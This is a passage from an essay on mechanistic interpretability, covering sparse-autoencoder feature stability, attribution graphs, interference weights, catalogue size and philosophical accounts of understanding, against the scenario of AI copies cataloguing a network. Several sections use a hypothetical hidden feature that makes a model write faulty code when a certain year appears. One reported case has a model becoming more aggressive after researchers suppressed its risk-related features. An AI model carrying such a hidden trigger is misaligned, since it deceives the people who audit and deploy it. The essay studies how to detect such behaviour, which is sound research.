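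Accurate reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on different amounts of activity from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Two companies' dictionaries could therefore get the same excellent score for reproducing the network's activity and still contain largely different features.

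### Whether there is one correct list

The instability could mean that some features are noise, or that different dictionaries divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated this by training 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none, and on average a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another dictionary. This is a better result than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test for a match was looser.

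Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details of the text, such as fragments of words. Yet they weren't random. Together, the unstable features of one dictionary covered much the same region of the network's activity as those of another, but the dictionaries divided that region differently.

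That is fairly good news for the catalogue, but the measurements are averages, so a feature that matters a great deal on one input in ten million would hardly affect them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that a single correct list exists. They start by assuming that a network's activity f on a text x is exactly a sum of features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

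Here each a is a feature's direction, each z is the feature's strength on that text, M is the total number of features, and at most K of them are active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activity exactly with fewer than K active features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K active features for some texts.

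They explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and has room for only a few words. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better than a single word for the pair, which seems to save room but needs a second word, meaning "without the pavement", to describe a tree on its own.

One of the theorem's conditions is that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. In the coloured shapes example, something could be strongly blue and only slightly square. A single "blue square" feature can't describe that, so the theorem rules it out. If blue and square were always either fully present or absent, the compound feature could describe the activity, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Real networks may well contain both kinds of case. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could take such a strong conclusion as a reason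 to doubt the assumption behind it.

The theory's predictions held up in the tests. It predicts that the most common features will survive as dictionaries grow. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features were harder to find in medium-sized dictionaries but came back in the largest. This suggests that splitting can be temporary and that a big enough dictionary would have both the broad feature and its finer versions. However, these experiments used embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search and don't write anything, so it isn't clear that dictionaries for a chatbot would behave the same way.

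On this evidence, a large network probably has a core of features that appear in most good dictionaries, and a remainder that each dictionary divides differently. A careful catalogue could record how often each feature appeared in repeated runs. For the unstable features, it might be better to describe the region they share than to write a separate entry for each.

### Tracing one prompt

Even a complete list of features would not show how the network uses them. Researchers have made the most progress on this by studying one prompt at a time. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced the main method. Researchers first build a replacement model, which swaps the network's neurons for parts that imitate them and are easier to interpret. They then run a prompt through this model, note which features are active, and calculate how much each one contributed to later features and to the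 output. The result is an attribution graph, which shows the active features as points and their contributions as arrows.

For the earlier question about the capital of Dallas's state, the graph would show the steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". It would leave out other features that can activate or suppress the "Texas" feature but weren't active on this prompt. Global circuit analysis, which describes the circuit for all inputs, would have to include them.

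The graphs often fail even for single prompts. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples came from these successes. One cause was that the graphs did not explain why attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens in a text, selected particular tokens. On many prompts, that was the main thing to explain. The researchers have since extended the method to trace this selection back to features, which should help, though it's unclear by how much.

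AI copies would help here because they could trace millions of prompts in parallel. They might notice the same route through "Texas" in thousands of graphs and write a single entry for it. But the entry would describe only what happened on those prompts, so it would leave out any connection that none of them used.

### Interference weights

The direct way to describe a circuit for all inputs is to list the weights between its features. But a network in superposition stores its features in shared neurons, so the connections between features are mixed together too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that this mixing may be the main obstacle to global circuit analysis.

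The earlier example with three features in two neurons shows the problem. That network's only job is to store each feature and read it back, so each feature should affect its own reading and no other. These are the weights it actually has between features:

| | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A present | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature B present | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
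| Feature C present | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The 1s alone would do the network's job. The −0.5s, called interference weights, exist only because three arrows have to fit on a flat sheet. When B is also present, the −0.5 from B to A makes A read 0.5 instead of 1, and removing that weight would correct the reading. Someone who didn't know the network's purpose might write an entry stating that A inhibits B and C. The entry would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that the inhibition serves a purpose.

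The two kinds of weight are easy to tell apart in this example because the useful ones are larger, but that isn't always the case. In a small language model, Anthropic's researchers had earlier studied a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Some of its interference weights were as large as some of its useful ones, so the researchers couldn't separate the two just by ignoring the small weights.

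Olah and colleagues discuss two more principled tests. One compares the network's weights with those it would have if it had room for every feature. The other removes a weight and checks whether the network performs worse. Both take too much computation for a large model, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. The researchers were training dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worried that they would eventually need billions. With a hundred times as many features, there would be 10,000 times as many possible connections to test.

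They also tried signs of a weight's usefulness that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average contribution and how often it has any effect. In toy networks, these signs looked much more promising when the researchers judged them on finding the most important weights instead of on finding as many useful weights as possible. Finding the most important weights might be enough for many purposes.

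Whether a catalogue can leave out the interference weights depends on what people want to know. These weights reveal little about what training was building, but they do affect the output. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore the weights when studying whether a model has the aims its developers intended, but they aren't fully convinced. They also ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

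The problem is much smaller on a single prompt. A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a weight, so inactive features contribute nothing, whatever their weights. Anthropic's team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

### Correct labels and unknown roles

A description of what activates a feature may also be a poor guide to what the feature does, though sometimes it is a good one. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on many kinds of faulty code. When they amplified it on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they strongly suppressed it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the fault.

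Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of that model, describes a contrasting case in which researchers suppressed features for risky actions and the model became more aggressive. A likely explanation is that the features were active when the model recognised an action as risky, and that this recognition helped to restrain it. The label "risky actions" would fit both a feature that encourages such actions and one that discourages them, so someone who relied on it to make the model safer could make it more dangerous.

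The name can also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the 2024 study, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. The best-known feature was named for the Golden Gate Bridge, and according to the notes, most of the text that activated it had nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that its weaker activations included other landmarks and similar bridges, but they thought this mattered less because strong activations have the most effect on what the model does. Both points may be right, but a catalogue that recorded only the name would not show the disagreement.

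A well-known experiment in neuroscience suggests that complete data and careful tests may not be enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple chip from early home computers. They had its complete wiring and could record every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains. They removed transistors one at a time to see which games would still start, looked for transistors whose activity followed the screen's brightness, and searched for patterns in activity across whole regions.

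The analyses produced many results, but none recovered the design that engineers already knew, in which the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and carries them out. For example, some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one of the games. Each transistor carries out a small general operation, which one game may need and another may not. A researcher who didn't know this might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

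AI copies would build the catalogue with similar methods, looking for what each part responds to and then suppressing it to see what changes. The experiment shows the limits of only certain methods, though, and people who know about computers can work out a good deal from a chip's wiring. Sparse autoencoders also try to find meaningful units first, which nobody did for the transistors. But Jonas and Kording could tell that their analyses had failed because they already knew how the chip worked, and nobody has the design of a large language model to check a catalogue against.

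### Reading 34 million entries

Suppose now that the catalogue is complete, including the connections that matter, and that someone wants to know what it implies about the network as a whole. If an entry takes 50 tokens, 34 million entries come to 1.7 billion tokens. Assume that an AI copy can read 1 million tokens at once and write a summary one-tenth as long. The copies could then work in levels, with each level reading the summaries from the one before:

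| Level | Tokens to read | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 billion | 1,700 |
| 2 | 170 million | 170 |
| 3 | 17 million | 17 |
| 4 | 1.7 million | 2 |
| 5 | 170,000 | 1 |

The last copy reads 170,000 tokens about 34 million entries, or one token for every 200 entries. If the catalogue included only the 12 million features that were active, four levels would be enough, and the last copy would read one token for every 20 entries.

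This loss needn't matter if the entries are repetitive. A few words can summarise the features for all the London boroughs quite well. It matters more when two features are important only in combination. Each copy at the first level reads 20,000 entries, so the chance that any particular pair reaches the same copy is about 1 in 1,700. Suppose a feature for a certain year and a feature for deliberately faulty code together make the model do something strange. If the two entries go to different copies, neither copy has much reason to mention its entry, and the connection may be lost by the second level. Sorting the entries by topic would bring related features together, but these two are on different topics.

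Checking every pair would avoid this, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs, so 30,000 agents each checking one pair per second would need about 600 years. Some behaviour may also depend on combinations of three or even ten features.

Most of those pairs of features never interact. If 300 features are active on a token, they form only about 45,000 pairs, and the entries for all 300 would take up just 15,000 tokens. So a copy that could look up entries could investigate why the model wrote a particular word by reading the relevant ones in full, without needing the summaries. That doesn't work as well for questions like whether any input would make the model behave in a certain way, because nobody knows in advance which entries are relevant.

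### Families, motifs and simpler networks

The feature families that Olah hoped for would make the number of entries less of a problem. In image networks, the members of a family often differ only in orientation, size or colour, and the circuits that connect them vary in the same regular way. In those cases, one entry can describe the whole family and its connections. Researchers also found motifs, patterns of connection that recur in different circuits.

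The catalogue would have to shrink to 20,000 entries, each covering an average of 1,700 features, for one copy to read it all at once. A 50-fold reduction, like the one in the analysis of curve detectors, would still leave 680,000 entries and 34 million tokens. Grouping families of features into larger families might shrink the catalogue enough, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, features with similar directions tended to have related meanings. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, had neighbours for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. This helps with sorting features, but a group on one topic is less useful than a family whose members follow a rule, because the reader still has to learn what each feature in the group does.

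Olah also pointed to networks designed with separate branches. Similar features gathered in the same branch, and a small experiment suggested that undivided networks contain the same grouping, hidden in their weights. AI copies could search for such groups by looking for features with strong connections to each other. Superposition complicates this search. A network works best when unrelated features share neurons, since they seldom occur together, but this sharing creates interference weights between those features. The copies would have to remove these weights before they could trust the groups.

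If different networks have the same features, some of the work could also carry over from one model to the next. Olah thought this was likely, at least to some extent. The unstable dictionaries make this harder to check, because two lists of features can differ even when they come from the same network.

Another approach is to train networks that are simpler to begin with. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models in which the researchers forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task, and studied what was left.

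One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. What remained was small enough to describe completely:

1. The model records single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
2. Two neurons turn this into one signal that there is a quotation mark and another for which kind it is.
3. An attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.
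4. The model predicts the matching mark.

This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. That is much closer to an account of how something works than a list of labels is. They could explain only part of more complicated behaviour, such as tracking a variable's data type, but the partial explanation still helped predict what the model would do.

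For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made its circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models could be both more capable and simpler in their circuits, so there may be no fixed limit on how capable a model with simple circuits can be, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run. Those that OpenAI built were far smaller than leading models, and the researchers hadn't interpreted large parts of their computation. A description of a sparse model also doesn't explain how an existing chatbot works, though the researchers hope eventually to extract sparse circuits from ordinary networks already in use.

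## What counts as understanding

The circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model has four steps, and anyone who reads them can understand how it works. A harder case is a person who has a perfect, searchable catalogue of a network, with 34 million entries. She can look up any part of the network, but she has read almost none of the catalogue and couldn't remember it all even if she read it. Whether she understands the network depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

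### Six accounts of understanding

Understanding is usually harder to gain than knowledge. A person can know that it's raining just by looking outside, even if she doesn't know what causes rain. To understand something, she normally has to see how it connects to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys the main views of what this involves.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that people understand a subject when they grasp how the pieces of information about it are related, including which ones explain which. The information must be true, but it doesn't have to come from a reliable source. He imagines a reader with dyslexia who misreads a history book full of errors, and by sheer luck every misreading turns out to be true. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the history. Other philosophers think that so much luck rules out understanding.

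Catherine Elgin also cares about how ideas fit together, but she is less strict about truth. She argues that slightly false claims can still help people understand, such as the ideal gas law, which ignores the attraction between molecules. She also expects people who understand something to be able to apply it to new cases.

Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone might believe a friend who tells her that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why giving is right, in Hills's view, she must be able to use that connection, for example by drawing further conclusions from it.

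Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand something when they have a theory of it that is intelligible to them, meaning they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing exact calculations. This depends on their skills, so a theory may be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another. De Regt distinguishes this from the feeling of understanding, which is often mistaken. For instance, many people wrongly think they know how a helicopter stays in the air.

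Kareem Khalifa doubts that understanding requires any abilities beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. On his account, people understand why something happens if they know a correct explanation of it. They understand it better if they know more of the relevant explanations and how they relate, and if they have compared them with rival explanations as scientists do.

The last account comes from Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He argues that people who understand something can produce a lot of useful information about it from a small amount they keep in their heads.

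### Testing the user of a perfect catalogue

These accounts suggest five tests of whether the catalogue's user understands the network. She should be able to say why the network did something, predict what would happen if part of it changed, change its behaviour successfully, give a short overview of it, and apply what she has learned to new cases. None of these philosophers seems to have had such a catalogue in mind, so applying their accounts to it involves some guesswork.

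She does well on why-questions. Suppose she wants to know why the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the search tool finds 300 active features, their entries come to about 11,000 words, which she can read in 45 minutes. She then knows that the model went from Dallas through Texas to Austin. That is a correct explanation, so Khalifa would probably say she understands why the model answered "Austin". Kvanvig would agree if she sees how the steps are connected. Hills would want to know whether she can also work out why the model answers "Sacramento" when the question is about Oakland.

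Some philosophers doubt that people can understand something just by reading an entry about it, because they think people have to see the connections for themselves. Stephen Grimm replies that if a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", you understand at once why they're late. But this works because you already know about traffic. An entry about Texas is easy to understand for the same reason, but readers might learn very little from an entry about a concept that people don't have.

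Predicting the effects of a change is harder. Grimm describes understanding as having a map of what depends on what, and being able to follow a change in one place through to the others. The catalogue's user can look up the immediate effects of suppressing the "Texas" feature. But if each feature affects 100 others, the change could reach 10,000 features in two steps and a million in three. She could get the right answer by running the altered network on a computer, but so could anyone who had the weights and no catalogue. Wilkenfeld says that someone who knows only which button to push doesn't understand much. De Regt's account also requires her to have a rough idea of the result before the computer finishes. She can probably meet these requirements for small changes traced over a few steps, but not for changes whose effects spread widely.

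The catalogue would help her a great deal with interventions. Anthropic's researchers made a model more aggressive by suppressing features for risky actions. In a perfect catalogue, they would have seen beforehand that those features restrain the model. If she uses a catalogue entry like this to work out which feature to change, she has the kind of ability Hills asks for, at least in that case.

Success at controlling a network is weaker evidence of understanding on its own, though. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay arguing that neural networks are not inherently mysterious, says that understanding should enable control and mentions a network that solved mazes in search of cheese. The first simple method researchers tried mostly stopped it from seeking the cheese. They had learned something about the network, but not necessarily very much, since an intervention can work even when the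 people using it don't know why.

She fails the overview test unless someone else has already found a short account of the network. She can use a search tool to answer the questions she thinks to ask, but she may not know which questions are important. Kvanvig and Elgin would count this against her because she doesn't grasp how the whole subject fits together. Wilkenfeld would too, because she has nothing compact from which to reconstruct it. Khalifa's account is the most favourable to her, because she may know many correct explanations without being able to summarise them, although she would understand better if she knew how they were related.

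New cases could mean new prompts or new networks. The catalogue covers new prompts, since it includes every connection that matters. A new network has different weights and needs a new catalogue. A good car mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen. Similarly, a user of the catalogue who had noticed that image networks often contain opposed pairs, like the detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, would know to look for them in a new network. But she could also use the search tool for years without noticing the pattern. Elgin, Hills and Wilkenfeld would all want her to have learned the pattern, not just to have a catalogue that contains it.

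So she can come to understand almost any small piece of the network when she needs to. But saying that she understands the network would be misleading, except perhaps on a generous reading of Khalifa.

### The complete description that everyone already has

Researchers who trained a network already have a complete description of it, because they have every weight and know every operation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that having this description doesn't make anyone feel they grasp how the network works. If a complete description were enough for understanding, researchers wouldn't need the catalogue. Otherwise, the catalogue may not give them understanding either, since it is a second complete description.

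Unlike a list of weights, catalogue entries are tested and readable. A user can search the catalogue for everything to do with faulty code, which nobody can do with the weights. An entry also describes what would happen if she amplified a feature, and cites the experiment that showed it. The tests matter more on some accounts of understanding than on others. Khalifa holds that understanding requires knowledge, so the user needs good grounds for believing the entries. On Kvanvig's account, she could understand from entries that were true by luck, although she would have no way of telling them from false ones.

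But the reply works better for single entries than for the whole catalogue. At 50 tokens each, 34 million entries come to about 1.3 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years, roughly a working life, to read them all, even without the connections, and would have forgotten most of them by the end.

*Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) treats accuracy and intelligibility as two separate scales on which understanding can be better or worse. On these scales, the network's weights are perfectly accurate but almost completely unintelligible. A perfect catalogue would be nearly as accurate. Each entry would be far more intelligible than the weights, but the catalogue as a whole would be only somewhat more intelligible.

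### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression describes more exactly what the catalogue's user lacks. On this account, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. She also needs some sense of which information is relevant.

He gives the example of a student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam. The student could write it out quickly, but if he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician probably couldn't recite the proof at all, but she remembers the general strategy and the rules of the system and can reconstruct the rest. She understands the proof better than the student, even though he has memorised more of it.

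Wilkenfeld borrows his measure from statistics, where it is known as minimum description length. It adds two quantities:

total length = length of the rule + length of the data once the rule is known

Suppose a model has features for 1,000 words in each of 20 languages, which makes 20,000 features. Describing each one in a separate 50-token entry would take 1 million tokens. A rule such as "each feature responds to word X in language Y" takes perhaps 50 tokens, and the lists of words and languages take about 1,000 more. If 500 features don't follow the rule, their separate entries add 25,000 tokens. The total is about 26,000 tokens, nearly 40 times fewer. Someone who knows the rule and the exceptions can reconstruct everything in the original entries.

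Both terms are necessary. A rule that ignored the 500 exceptions would be shorter but wrong about those features. A rule complicated enough to fit every feature might be as long as the catalogue. If the data were measurements, such a rule would also fit their random errors and so predict new measurements poorly. Wilkenfeld thinks compression is valuable mainly because a short description that fits the data well probably captures a real pattern, which people can use on cases they haven't seen.

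Something similar seems to happen inside networks during grokking, when a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then quite suddenly does well on the new ones too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls when this happens, as if it had replaced memorised examples with something more general. This supports the link between short descriptions and doing well on new cases, though it doesn't show that human understanding is compression.

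An ordinary file compressor could shrink the catalogue without helping anyone understand the network better. Wilkenfeld answers that people must be able to use the compressed form to reconstruct what they need. The shortest form isn't always the most usable. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, but most people find this more economical system much harder to follow.

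The account also explains why looking things up adds little to understanding. Wilkenfeld accepts that scientists who need calculators can understand their subject, because they know what sort of answer to expect and why the calculation is the right one. They may also remember earlier results. But knowing whom to ask is not understanding, and using a search tool is much like asking someone.

Understanding can't be compression alone, because two summaries of the same length may differ in how well they show which parts depend on which. *Compressing Graphs*, a later philosophical model, combines compression with dependence by treating what a person understands as a graph of connected items that she can compress. A catalogue of circuits already has the form of a graph, but it still has to be compressed.

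Even an uncompressed catalogue could be valuable as raw material. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* gives the example of Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of astronomical observations. Johannes Kepler needed them to find his laws of planetary motion, although the tables themselves were not an understanding of the planets.

### Knowledge that may not compress

Kepler could describe the motion of the planets with a few simple rules, but a language model may not follow rules that simple. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, though people have written instruction books for centuries. Whatever short list of rules a player learns, the rules left off it would still improve her play a good deal.

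They think general intelligence should be even harder to compress, because it depends on so many arbitrary facts about the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which no general principle implies. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know a good deal about each. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* similarly argues that any system that predicted human writing as well as a language model does would have to represent just as much of the world, so replacing neural networks with another design wouldn't make the knowledge simpler.

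Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people may understand how a network learns without understanding what it has learned. The code that defines and trains an image classifier can take fewer than 100 lines, and students learn it in an ordinary course. They can then change the code, train a different network and predict some of its behavior. The trained weights are millions of numbers that are useful for little except the task they already perform.

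Knowing how a network was trained counts as understanding by several of the five tests. Someone who knows the training method can give a short overview and apply it to new networks, which the catalogue's user can't do. But she can't tell from the method why a particular model answered "Austin", or whether it contains a feature that makes it write faulty code in a certain year. A model with that feature and one without it might have the same training code but different training data. Her knowledge and the catalogue user's are complementary, and neither is a good substitute for the other.

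Facts about balloons may also be less of a problem than Lillicrap and Kording suggest. A librarian can understand how a library works without reading the books. If a network keeps its facts fairly separate from the procedures that use them, people could understand the procedures and look up the facts. A catalogue would be very good for that, but much less useful if the facts and procedures were thoroughly mixed. Lillicrap and Kording were also writing in 2019, before researchers had traced circuits in large language models, and they accepted that someone might find a useful intermediate language for describing networks.

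### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how much an explanation of a network compresses it, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. If the explanation captures how the network works, the proof should be much shorter than checking every input.

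Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The researchers examined one network and found that it gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Measurements on the other networks showed the same mechanism.

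Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a record of that calculation on the particular network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A shorter one uses the fact that attention and copying are separate steps. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, for example, the researchers proved that if the network gets certain simpler versions right, such as 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31, it must also get the original right. So they needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention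 depends almost entirely on how large a number is, which let the researchers handle many small numbers together.

An explanation always leaves something out. The proof has to assume that whatever is missing does as much harm as it possibly could, since otherwise it wouldn't be a proof. These are some of the results:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
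| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without a technique for tightening the estimate | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much the explanation leaves open. It counts the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is right. Across 102 kinds of proof, those that left less unexplained tended to be shorter.

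Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees. The second proof in the table needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, and its guarantee is another 25 points weaker. Length alone is a bad measure of understanding, because the shortest possible proof takes no work and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation has to give a strong guarantee with a short proof. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted their simplified picture more closely.

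*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. That could be very useful for a catalogue written by AI copies. The copies might persuade one another with descriptions that are wrong, but a proof either works or doesn't. *Compact Proofs* (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides from the same team, includes automated interpretability among the intended uses.

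The method is a long way from working on a chatbot. The networks in the experiment had a single layer, and the researchers couldn't find a shorter way to handle the copying step. Their biggest difficulty was noise, meaning small irregularities with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. Gibson and colleagues give an example in which estimating an error of about 1.8 one step at a time produced a bound of about 97. In a network with many layers, such bounds could grow until the guarantee was worthless, even if the explanation was right in every way people cared about.

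A short proof may also be impossible for a person to follow. A computer can run two million operations almost instantly, but a human reader can't work through that many. Proof length measures how much an explanation reduces the work of checking a network, not who understands the explanation.

### Opaque to whom?

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to someone at a given time if she doesn't then know everything relevant to how it works. The same long division is opaque to a small child but not to an accountant. A process is essentially opaque to someone if a being of her kind could never know all that is relevant.

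By Humphreys's definition, a large network would still be opaque to the catalogue's user, but might not be to an AI that could hold every entry in mind at once. Even that AI might not understand the network, as Wilkenfeld's example of the memorising student shows. But the definition rules out the common mistake of treating opacity as a property of the network alone.

Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that a superhuman AI could understand networks that no person can. But even an AI far more capable than any person might fail to understand them. That wouldn't show that nobody ever could, because the AI might have failed because it lacked the right tools or couldn't think about enough at once, rather than because there was no shorter description to find.

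If the obstacle were a lack of tools, the situation would resemble the one before sparse autoencoders, when researchers could study single neurons in a language model indefinitely without finding most of its features. More AI copies would then help only if they could invent better tools. Thousands of copies might try different ideas in parallel, and only one would need to succeed. Copies that could only run existing methods would produce the same unsatisfactory results faster.

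An AI with the right tools but too little capacity may still fail because the answer depends on more pieces than it can consider together. Extra copies increase the total amount the AI can read, but each copy has the same limit. They solve the problem when the work can be divided among them, but not when two crucial entries end up with different copies. A better way to compress the entries, or a single system with a larger working memory, would be a more direct remedy. Whether many limited copies could understand something together is a further question.

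If no shorter description exists, AI copies can't create one. They could still store the long description and look things up in it, which may be good enough for many practical purposes. This cause is also the hardest to establish, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of any given data. Even after years of failure, a shorter description might exist that nobody has found. Some parts of a network, such as its rules of grammar, may compress very well even when others don't.

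Experiments could help show which cause is responsible. If an AI understood a network better with more working memory but the same tools, capacity was probably the problem. If a new tool let even weaker models succeed, the tools were the problem. If proofs of a network's performance never became much shorter than checking every input, regardless of the tools or the AI's capability, that would be some evidence that no shorter description exists.

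A related argument, made by some critics of interpretability, is that advanced AI systems in a complicated world will be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without calculating its position on every day in between. A process can be irreducible even when its description is short. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off depending on their neighbours, take only a few lines, yet no general method predicts what every starting pattern will eventually do. If advanced AI systems are like this, even a perfect account of the network's parts wouldn't allow anyone to predict its behaviour without running it in its real surroundings.

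The argument is plausible for exact, long-range predictions. An AI agent that works for a week will read web pages and receive messages that nobody could have listed in advance, and a small difference on Monday may have large effects by Friday. The argument is less convincing against understanding in general. An ecologist who can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest may still have a good idea of which species will be common, and may be able to explain afterwards why that tree grew there. The small networks that Gross and colleagues studied allow a shortcut for at least one question, since the researchers could guarantee 95 per cent accuracy with a tiny fraction of the work of checking every input. Nobody has shown whether large models are irreducible for the questions people most want answered. If they are, more copies could run more trials at the same time, but each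 trial would still have to run in full.

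## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

Someone with a perfect catalogue can understand many small pieces of a network without understanding the whole. But thousands of AI copies would have written and tested the entries, so perhaps the copies understand the network together, even if each knows only its own share. Philosophers have mainly argued about whether groups in cases like this have knowledge, and only recently about whether they have understanding.

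Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, set out the problem for teams of researchers, such as the 99 physicists who signed one short paper. A version for the catalogue could go like this:

- A has tested one feature and knows that it responds to a certain year.
- B has tested another feature and knows that it makes the network write faulty code.
- C takes A's result on trust, traces the connections, and works out that mentioning the year activates B's feature.
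- D takes the results of B and C on trust, and concludes that the network will write faulty code when a prompt mentions that year.
- E hears this from D.

None of the five has all the evidence. Hardwig argues that if the conclusion counts as knowledge, either D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of all five knows it, although no single member does. Rejecting both would mean that much of modern science isn't knowledge, because scientists constantly rely on results they haven't checked. Hardwig thinks group knowledge may be easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something understands it and has the evidence for it.

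Vicarious understanding seems even odder than vicarious knowledge. Hardwig imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, while having no idea himself what a quark is. Perhaps he would then know that the statement is true, but he wouldn't understand it. E knows what years and faulty code are, yet couldn't explain how one leads to the other. E could ask the other four people for their notes and soon understand all of it, but no one could do that with millions of entries. If anything understands the whole in that case, it would have to be the group.

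### What a group can know

The simplest view is that a group knows something when all or most of its members know it. If 10,000 copies split 34 million entries equally, each would write 3,400, and only one copy would know any given entry. On this view, the group would know everything all the copies learned in training, but nothing in the catalogue.

Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members openly commit to accepting it together, whatever they privately think. A committee can therefore believe that a plan is sound even if none of its members does. Critics object that people can choose what to accept but not what to believe. If the copies agreed to treat every entry as correct, that would look more like a policy than a belief, and it would not be evidence that the entries were right.

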